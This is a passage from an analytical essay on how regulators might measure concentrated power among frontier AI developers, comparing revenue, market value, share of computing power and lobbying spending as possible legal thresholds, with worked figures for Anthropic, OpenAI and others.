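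Audited revenue also lags behind a developer's growth. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's annual revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. A law covering developers with more than $10 billion of revenue in their last audited year would have excluded Anthropic throughout 2026, although its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter alone. The quarterly figures are available sooner, but they are unaudited.

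A private company need not publish either kind of figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion, became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were verified by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI prefers to announce annualised revenue, or run rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, the usual method is to multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, though Anthropic treats monthly subscriptions separately and multiplies them by 12. The method can work well. Fortune (2026) reported a run rate of $47 billion for Anthropic in May, and four times its second-quarter revenue was $46 billion. But no auditor checks a run rate, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

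### Gross and net

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through cloud companies but record those sales differently. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, which is called gross booking. For certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, which is called net booking. Semafor puts that share at 20 cents of each dollar.

The accounting treatment depends on whether the developer is the principal, which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent that helps another party sell it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who thinks two companies with the same business model could legitimately reach different conclusions. But OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of inflating its figures in an internal memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight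 Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

The effect of switching between gross and net booking depends on which company has to switch. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would cut its revenue by only 6 to 10 percent. Since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, the cloud providers' cut must be roughly 12 to 20 percent of those sales. OpenAI's partners keep 80 percent, so gross booking would change its figure far more. Semafor reports that it would have added up to $8 billion a year, nearly a third of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $25 billion at the time.

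Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on each of two developers' models, half directly and half through cloud companies. One developer counts all of this spending as revenue and reports $60 billion. The other counts only 20 cents of each dollar spent through the clouds, so it reports $30 billion from direct sales plus $6 billion from the clouds, or $36 billion. A legal threshold of $50 billion in reported revenue would catch only the first, though the public depends on both to the same extent. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting everything final customers pay to use a company's models, whether they pay the developer or a cloud company. They would then need the cloud companies' records as well as the developer's.

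Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. In September, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $65 billion and OpenAI had about $40 billion. Axios calculates that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead if both companies booked revenue on a net basis.

High revenue does not mean that customers are stuck. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, so a few buyers have considerable leverage over it.

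### What a high share price can buy

Revenue measures what customers paid last quarter, while market value depends on expected profits. In principle, market value should therefore rise as soon as investors think a company will dominate, years before that dominance appears in its accounts. It reflects the forecasts of thousands of people with money at stake, and a government can check it every day for free.

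Companies can also use their shares as payment. SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares. Anthropic's share-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $415,000 per employee. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main holders of a non-voting class of its shares as "strategic business partners". Two of Anthropic's investors, Google and Amazon, are also its largest suppliers of computing.

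A company with a higher market value can raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake, so its existing owners give up less to fund each purchase. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last private round, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). To raise $100 billion at that valuation, a company has to sell shares equal to about 10 percent of its value. At $1.5 trillion, it has to sell less than 7 percent.

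A company that keeps issuing shares normally gives new shareholders some control. Anthropic's founders avoided this by creating a single special share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust elects most of the directors. The founders can therefore keep paying with shares without losing their majority, which makes shares more useful to them than to the managers of an ordinary listed company.

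### The profits behind $1.75 trillion

A share price can be turned back into the profits that would justify it. An investor who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk will pay $100 today for $110 in a year. That 10 percent is the discount rate, r. If a company will earn a profit of π next year, and profit then grows at a rate g for ever, its value today is

V = π ÷ (1 + r) + π(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + … = π ÷ (r − g)

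The sum has a finite value as long as r is larger than g. Rearranging gives π = V × (r − g). The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19. With a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 4 percent, the implied profit next year is $1.75 trillion × (0.10 − 0.04), or about $105 billion.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Its best quarter, annualized, would give an operating profit of $3.9 billion, about one twenty-seventh of what the formula requires. Alphabet's third-quarter net income, also annualized, is $106 billion. So on these assumptions, buyers were paying for a company that would earn about as much next year as Alphabet earns now.

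They presumably did not expect that so soon. Suppose instead that Anthropic makes no profit for five years. Investors who want 10 percent a year need the company to be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $2.82 trillion by the end of that time, and profit in the sixth year has to be $169 billion. The longer investors wait for profit, the larger it has to be. Both profit figures are a little low, because the formula counts only money that shareholders could take out, and a growing company must reinvest some of its profit.

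A developer might not need a monopoly to make $169 billion a year in profit. At Alphabet's 2025 operating margin of 32 percent, and ignoring tax, that would take about $530 billion in revenue, roughly eight times Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Several competing companies could each reach that revenue if AI came to do a large part of the world's office work.

Market value also can't distinguish a safe, moderate prospect from a small chance of total dominance. If complete control of the industry would be worth $10 trillion, a company with a 17.5 percent chance of winning it and no other value is worth $1.75 trillion. A company certain to earn ordinary returns on a very large business could be worth the same amount. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power. Every developer or parent in the table is worth more than $1 trillion at the same time, which suggests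 that investors are betting on a very big industry or spreading their bets over who will win it.

### Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, but it sold them at $83. Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*) and closed at about $1.75 trillion. InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* gives a share price of $88.91 around November 22, which implies a value of about $1.6 trillion. Thomas Terrats wrote in *Fortune* in December that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By December 4 the company was worth about $2.2 trillion.

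A trigger set at $1.7 trillion would have applied to Anthropic on its first day of trading, stopped applying a few days later and applied again by early December. The company's hold over customers is very unlikely to have changed that much in that time. With expected profit fixed at $105 billion, the formula gives a value of $1.5 trillion at an 11 percent discount rate and $2.1 trillion at 9 percent. Most of the gap between the offer price and the December price could therefore come from investors accepting a return two percentage points lower.

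Share prices in the rest of the sector were no steadier. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent on December 4, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, although the company was selling the same chips to the same buyers as the day before.

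OpenAI has no daily share price, and its valuation is in some ways worse evidence. In September the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors had committed about $11 billion by early December. The headline valuation therefore rests on what a small group agreed to pay for less than 1 percent of the company.

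A law could use a twelve-month average of market value, which would smooth out most of the volatility. But it would also lose much of the early warning that made market value attractive, since the average would take months to catch up after a company's value doubled. And once crossing the threshold carries a cost, investors will take that cost into account, so market value will partly reflect the rule it is supposed to trigger.

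Any fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated. A $1 trillion threshold would have covered no company in 2015 but would now cover all five developers or their parents. *Market Actors*, an unfinished paper on competition in AI, estimates that the ten most valuable companies of 2015 were worth $3.6 trillion, or about 6 percent of the $62 trillion total for all listed companies. The top seven are now worth $22 trillion, or 19 percent of a $115 trillion total. A threshold set as a share of total market value would go out of date more slowly.

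### Does size go with power?

The longest record of company size comes from a century of American tax statistics compiled by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) reports that the largest 0.1 percent of corporations held 47 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 percent in the 2010s. Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services and retail afterwards. It rose more in industries that spent heavily on research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann conclude that economies of scale have become stronger.

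This is evidence against Brandeis's claim about efficiency. If giant firms were mostly bloated, industries should not have done better as the giants took over. The implications for his claim about freedom are less clear. The rise continued through decades of both strict and lax antitrust enforcement, and through both the New Deal and the Reagan years, so size alone does not seem to determine how democratic a country is. But the United States also passed many laws over that century to restrain large companies, and we cannot observe what would have happened without them.

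David Autor and colleagues studied "superstar" firms using US economic census data from 1982 to 2012. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales roughly doubled, from about 15 to 30 percent. Workers' share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, mainly because business shifted to large firms that already paid workers a smaller share. Productivity also grew faster in those industries. Both sides of the debate over concentration can cite these findings, because customers gained from efficient firms while workers as a group received a smaller share of income.

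Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019) that concentration came with falling prices and rising productivity in the 1990s, but with weaker investment, higher prices and market leaders that rivals seldom displaced after 2000. If they are right, a company can become large by being better and then stay large for other reasons. Its revenue would look much the same in both periods, so an overseer would have to check whether rivals could still take customers from it.

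Economists have also tried to correct market value for the efficiency problem by comparing it with what a company's assets would cost to replace. The ratio is Tobin's q, after the economist James Tobin:

q = market value ÷ replacement cost of assets

If q is well above 1, a rival could in theory buy the same assets for less than the company is worth, so competition should pull q back towards 1. If q stays high, something is keeping rivals out. Eric Lindenberg and Stephen Ross proposed q as a measure of monopoly profit in *Tobin's q Ratio and Industrial Organization* (1981). In 1984, Michael Smirlock, Thomas Gilligan and William Marshall found that q rose with a firm's market share but not with the concentration of its industry, which fits Demsetz's view that leading firms succeed because they are better than their rivals.

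The ratio's denominator is hard to measure for AI developers, because accountants record buildings and chips but mostly not what a company has learned by training its models. One crude substitute is the money investors have put in. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June, and its listing and an accompanying private sale brought in about $119.5 billion more. The market valued the company at $1.75 trillion, nearly seven times that total. The high multiple may mean that investors expect profits that rivals can't compete away, or that Anthropic's staff have built something that would cost a newcomer far more than $260 billion to reproduce.

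## The case for share of computing power

AI developers spend most of the money they raise from investors on computing power, so a government could track their compute instead of their share prices. In Dahl's terms, compute is only a base of power, as money is. But a developer needs compute before it can train a leading model, and it needs the model before it can win customers. A growing share of compute should therefore be the earliest warning that power is becoming concentrated.

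### Why compute might move first

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the first full argument for watching compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone who gets hold of those can copy them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a small city, and outsiders can find those buildings and estimate what is in them. Only a few companies make the chips, and they can refuse to sell them. Sastry and colleagues were mainly interested in enforcing rules on AI, but for measuring a company's power, the relevant property of chips is that rivals cannot use those one developer has already taken.

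There are also economic reasons to expect compute to concentrate. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, summarises research by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on economies of scale in AI. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer that sells more has a lower average cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $4 to run for each unit sold, a developer that sells 500 million units has an average cost of $6, while a rival that sells 100 million has an average cost of $14. Economies of scope add to the gap, because the same model can write software, edit text and help with a diagnosis, and each extra use spreads the training cost further.

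Korinek and Vipra described a market that looked fiercely competitive. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. A regulator watching markups would have seen no cause for concern. But the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, making each generation harder for smaller companies to afford.

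Contracts for compute extend even further into the future, to years that revenue figures don't cover. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

### From megawatts to chips

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the group estimates this from electricity data, company filings, reported spending and studies of individual data centres. This works much better for some companies than for others.

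OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. An H100, with its share of the server and networking, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100s. With a plausible mix of old and new chips, OpenAI's capacity comes to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to support the estimate.

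The estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100-equivalents, starts from a competitor's guess. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and about half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt. The estimate fits fairly well with the size of one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, which alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. It fits less well with spending, since Anthropic had roughly three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025, perhaps because it grew late in the year or paid less for its chips.

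Google's chips are easier to count than DeepMind's part of them. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.42 million were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI's model assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half, because businesses use Gemini through Google's cloud, and 57 percent of the other half:

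0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million

Both percentages are largely guesswork. Meta's figure is too, because it is unknown how many of its chips are used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls its estimate of that split "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's figure is much easier to estimate, because nearly all its compute was at two sites in Memphis that SpaceX has described in public filings.

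Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The table gives the median result for December 2025 and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. The last two columns are calculated by division, and the last one uses two estimates of the world total, 16 million and 12 million.

| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
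|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7–10% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4–5% |

These figures are nearly a year old. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but spending figures suggest that the order has changed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would put them level.

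### Five companies or the whole world

The squares of the five shares in the table add up to an HHI of about 2,220. That is above the agencies' 1,800 line, but any market defined as five companies would be too, because the lowest possible score for five companies, when all are equal in size, is 2,000.

OpenAI's share looks smaller when measured against the world total than against the total for the five, where the same chips make up 28 percent. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11 percent of 16 million and 15 percent of 12 million, which accounts for Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply.

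On the larger total, the five developers together used 38 percent of the world's compute. Their contribution to a worldwide HHI scales with the square of that share, so it falls from 2,220 to 2,220 × 0.383², or about 330. On the smaller total, it is about 580. Other big users would add something, but the worldwide HHI would probably still be well below 1,800.

I would not expect a court to settle which denominator is right, because each suits a different worry. *Among companies racing to build the best model, the five are a reasonable group, though adding China's leading developers would lower the HHI.* The world total matters more for how far a developer could still grow, since it can outbid the people who are using the other chips now. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them, and quadruple it every year while the world total,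 which includes their own chips, triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

At this rate, the share would pass 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent in about five. The growth probably can't last that long, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already near $1 trillion a year. Still, an early indicator should pick up a share that doubles in two and a half years.

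The HHI for the five is also a poor guide to which developer leads. If DeepMind's compute were at the bottom of its range, with the others at their medians, OpenAI would lead comfortably and the HHI would be about 2,220. If DeepMind's compute were at the top, it would lead by a wide margin and the HHI would be about 2,450. An ordinary rental can move the index by more than half that difference. The data centre that Anthropic rented from SpaceX in May 2026 holds about 276,000 H100-equivalents, and moving that many from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table raises the HHI by about 125 points. American agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points, and this rental exceeds that threshold without any merger.

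At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 46 percent more compute than Anthropic, but by September 2026 Anthropic had far more revenue, so compute alone would have been a misleading early warning. Epoch AI also describes Anthropic as securing more compute in response to demand for its models, which means that in this case sales rose first. One pair of companies over nine months is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that compute is always a leading indicator.

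### Landlords and tenants

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. The five big cloud and platform companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta a little over a tenth. Even if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the 71 percent equally, the HHI for ownership would be at least 1,150, several times what the five developers contribute to the HHI for use.

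Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a chip to the cloud company that provides it, regardless of which developer uses it. A trigger based on ownership would therefore apply to Oracle, a cloud provider, but not to OpenAI, which rents computers.

The contracts that Anthropic disclosed before its share sale are the best evidence so far on whether cloud providers or the AI developers that rent from them have the power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, not far below the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

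Those are only 31 percent of Anthropic's total commitments of $895.4 billion, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. About $448 billion of the total falls due before the end of 2030. By comparison, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver in June 2026, according to Kahn. OpenAI's position may be similar, since Parekh put its compute commitments at $750 billion in September, though that figure may not cover the same things as Anthropic's total.

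Anthropic has reserved a lot of capacity, but that doesn't necessarily show strength, because a non-cancellable minimum protects the supplier. The published terms give Anthropic fewer guarantees that it will receive the computing power. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver, which would save it money but leave it without those computers. Either side can leave Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The main data centre in that deal was equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025, and its owner makes a competing model.

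Cloud providers also compete with the developers they supply. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that help them compete. The warning matters more when chips are scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the rental price of a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. During a shortage, a cloud provider with spare capacity can choose which developers get to grow.

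Cloud providers also depend on the AI developers that rent from them. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the order backlog of Amazon's cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have been using 58 percent of all Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and few other customers have software ready to run on them. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between four makes of chip. It has also begun leasing data centres through partners that do not sell rival models, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

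On this evidence, a developer that rents computing power under a long contract controls what it already has, but its cloud provider has considerable influence over how much more it gets. An overseer worried about who can use a million chips for a single purpose should measure each company's share of computing power used. If the worry is that a cloud company might starve a competitor, the overseer should measure the share owned and also look at who supplies whom, which neither share shows.

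### Algorithms, imitators and customers

A better algorithm can substitute for many chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, OpenAI's 46 percent lead over Anthropic equalled a little more than four months of progress, so one good algorithmic secret could have cancelled it. To catch up, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would need nearly three years of algorithmic progress that the leader lacked. If algorithms now improve faster than the paper estimated, both gaps equal fewer months of progress.

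The usual reply is that the developer with the most compute can use better algorithms too, and that finding them takes compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. I find this reply convincing only when the gap in compute is large, so the ranking of the top three in the table carries little information.

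*Imitation is a stronger objection.* Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a newcomer can also train its model on the answers of a better one. Fourteen companies overtook GPT-4 within 19 months, which shows how quickly a developer can lose its lead. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as not far behind the best. But a newcomer still needs computers to run its model. OpenAI uses half of its compute to serve about a billion people, and a company would need roughly that much to replace it. Imitation therefore weakens a developer's control over prices more than it weakens the advantage of running AI on a very large scale.

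A company could have an enormous share of computing power simply because its chatbot is popular, and compute that answers customers' questions isn't training a new model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, which left around 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research. On Epoch AI's reading of Alphabet's accounts, DeepMind may well have had more than that, so the top two developers in the table could swap places if ranked by research compute. Total compute is still relevant because a developer can move chips from customers to research, though it would lose sales and anger users. It indicates what a company could do if it accepted those consequences, while compute reserved for internal research is closer to what the company is doing now.

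A developer can't reassign chips it doesn't control, such as those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Counting those chips might raise OpenAI's share of the five developers' computing power from 28 to 33 percent. Epoch AI excludes them for OpenAI but includes the equivalent for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for that compute and OpenAI does not. If a law set a threshold of 30 percent, whether OpenAI exceeded it could depend on whether these chips were counted.

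### Secrecy and the choice of unit

Even an honest count of computing power depends on the unit. The standard unit, the H100-equivalent, is based on the peak number of simple calculations a chip can perform per second, but chips with the same peak can do very different amounts of useful work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times while its compute in H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times. A developer with the newest chips is therefore probably stronger than its share of compute suggests. Legislators face the same problem with the thresholds they have already written for the compute used to train a single model, though that is a different quantity from a company's share of all compute.

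Secrecy is the objection that a government could most easily remove, because the companies already know these numbers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they could publish the compute behind each model straight away. A regulator could also require total compute in the same confidential report as prices and costs, and check the developer's figure against the records of the cloud company that supplies the chips.

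This check works best for the companies whose computing power is already easiest to estimate. The top of the estimated range is only 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, about 1.7 times for OpenAI, and 2.5 times for DeepMind. Most of DeepMind's compute comes from chips that Google owns and allocates internally, so a regulator has no contract to compare with the report, and the allocation can change quickly.

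## The case for lobbying and influence over regulation

Regulators can demand reports from AI developers only if a legislature is willing to require them, so influence over the rules can disable all the other indicators. This influence is also hard to see, because governments record what companies spend on it but seldom record what they get in return.

### How an industry acquires its rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of capture theory, the economist George Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, restricting substitutes and fixing prices. In return, the industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need.

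Industries usually have more influence over regulation than the public because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and passes the money to ten companies. Few customers will fight over $5, but each company gains $50 million a year and can afford lobbyists to defend it. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not approved a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried goods too far for trucks to compete.

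Luigi Zingales's loop between money and political influence builds on this. He expected the loop's strength to depend on factors such as campaign finance laws and the independence of the courts and the press, and he did not think it was automatic. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word for AI because the big companies originated the regulations.

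However, a company's self-interest does not show that a rule is bad. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays were supported by both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition. An AI safety rule that a leading developer supports is hard to judge for the same reason, since the developer could want safety, less competition, or both.

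### What the lobbying records show

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, which gives researchers a long record. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti matched these reports to mergers between 1999 and 2017. They combined the spending of companies that later merged, so that the merger itself would not look like an increase, and followed the total over time. Lobbying rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher. A second method, which compared companies more and less exposed to mergers, gave the same result. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

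McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, studied the same years and reached a much less alarming conclusion. They assembled nearly a million lobbying records from more than 42,000 participants and tested whether lobbying was more concentrated in sectors where sales were more concentrated. The correlation was negative, and in some versions of the test significantly so. On average, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest lobbying spenders. Companies with more revenue spent more on lobbying, but a smaller share of their revenue.

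If lobbying grows with the square root of revenue, two equal companies that merge would spend about 29 percent less than they had separately, yet Cowgill, Prat and Valletti found an increase. A likely reason is Tim Wu's point that a few large companies can share the cost of influence more easily than many small ones. A merged company also keeps more of the benefit of its spending. McCarty and Shahshahani measured lobbying across the whole sector, which can still have thousands of other lobbyists.

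Both papers measure spending. McCarty and Shahshahani say that nobody can measure influence directly across so many participants, and they use spending as a substitute because other research links lobbying to favourable policy.

*The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, by Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim, estimates how much lobbying raises a company's revenue. Successful companies can afford more lobbying, so comparing companies that lobby a lot with those that lobby little would not isolate its effect. Huneeus and Kim therefore used changes in political connections that a company had not caused, such as its local member of Congress joining an important committee. They estimated that 10 percent more lobbying raised revenue by 3 percent. Their model also implied that lobbying lowered American productivity by 22 percent, but that figure depends heavily on how the model represents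 the economy.

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) covers all the federal energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed but earned an average return of over 130 percent. When the stakes are large, lobbying can be very profitable even for a company that has hardly any power over the result. For example, if $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of a $2.3 billion benefit by a tenth of a percentage point, it brings an expected $2.3 million, a return of 130 percent, but the company's power over that policy is only 0.001 by Dahl's measure.

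### Why is there so little money in politics?

Companies spend far less on politics than one would expect if political favours were so valuable, a puzzle Gordon Tullock raised in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972). Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took it up again in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They noted that the defence industry gave candidates and parties about $10 million around the 2000 election, when the government was spending more than $130 billion a year on defence procurement. They also reviewed some 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, money had no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that most political giving is more like giving to a cause than making an investment.

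AI companies' low spending on lobbying is even more puzzling, given how much they could gain from favorable rules. A rule that raised Anthropic's market value by 1 percent would be worth about $22 billion to its shareholders, roughly 6,000 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

One answer is that an extra dollar buys very little, as Kang's estimate suggests, and that voters punish politicians who put donors' interests ahead of theirs. A more worrying answer is that the threat of spending may be enough to influence politicians. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a political fund financed by cryptocurrency companies, raised a huge sum and used it to punish candidates who favoured stricter rules. Once a few politicians have lost that way, others may change their positions to avoid becoming targets, without the fund spending anything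 on them. A company with that much influence could spend little on lobbying, so low spending is not good evidence of weakness.

### Lobbying by the AI developers in 2026

The table gives federal lobbying spending in the first two quarters of 2026 for four of the five frontier developers or their parents. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The last column divides lobbying spending by revenue, using 2025 totals from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for Meta and Google. OpenAI's ratio is a range because its revenue for the quarter is uncertain.

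| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Lobbying per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | 1.3 cents (2025) |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | 0.3 cents (2025) |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | 1.7 cents (Q2 2026) |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | 1.2–1.9 cents (Q2 2026) |

A table of lobbying figures can miss major forms of political influence. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then worked in the administration for several months, but neither activity counts as lobbying.

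Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. But its revenue grew faster, so its lobbying spending fell from 6.7 cents per $100 of revenue in 2025 to 1.7 cents in the second quarter of 2026. McCarty and Shahshahani found the same pattern across companies. A trigger based on lobbying as a share of revenue would have flagged Anthropic when it was small and stopped flagging it as it became one of the largest AI companies.

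OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The combined total equals 4.4 cents per $100 of Anthropic's revenue alone. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It spent almost the same amount, $5.8 million, in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

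Even totals based on these official numbers can differ. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures Stan gives for them add up to $4.4 million. POGO may be including the income that outside lobbying firms report, which a company with its own lobbyists should already have counted in its total. A law with a dollar threshold would first have to specify which payments count.

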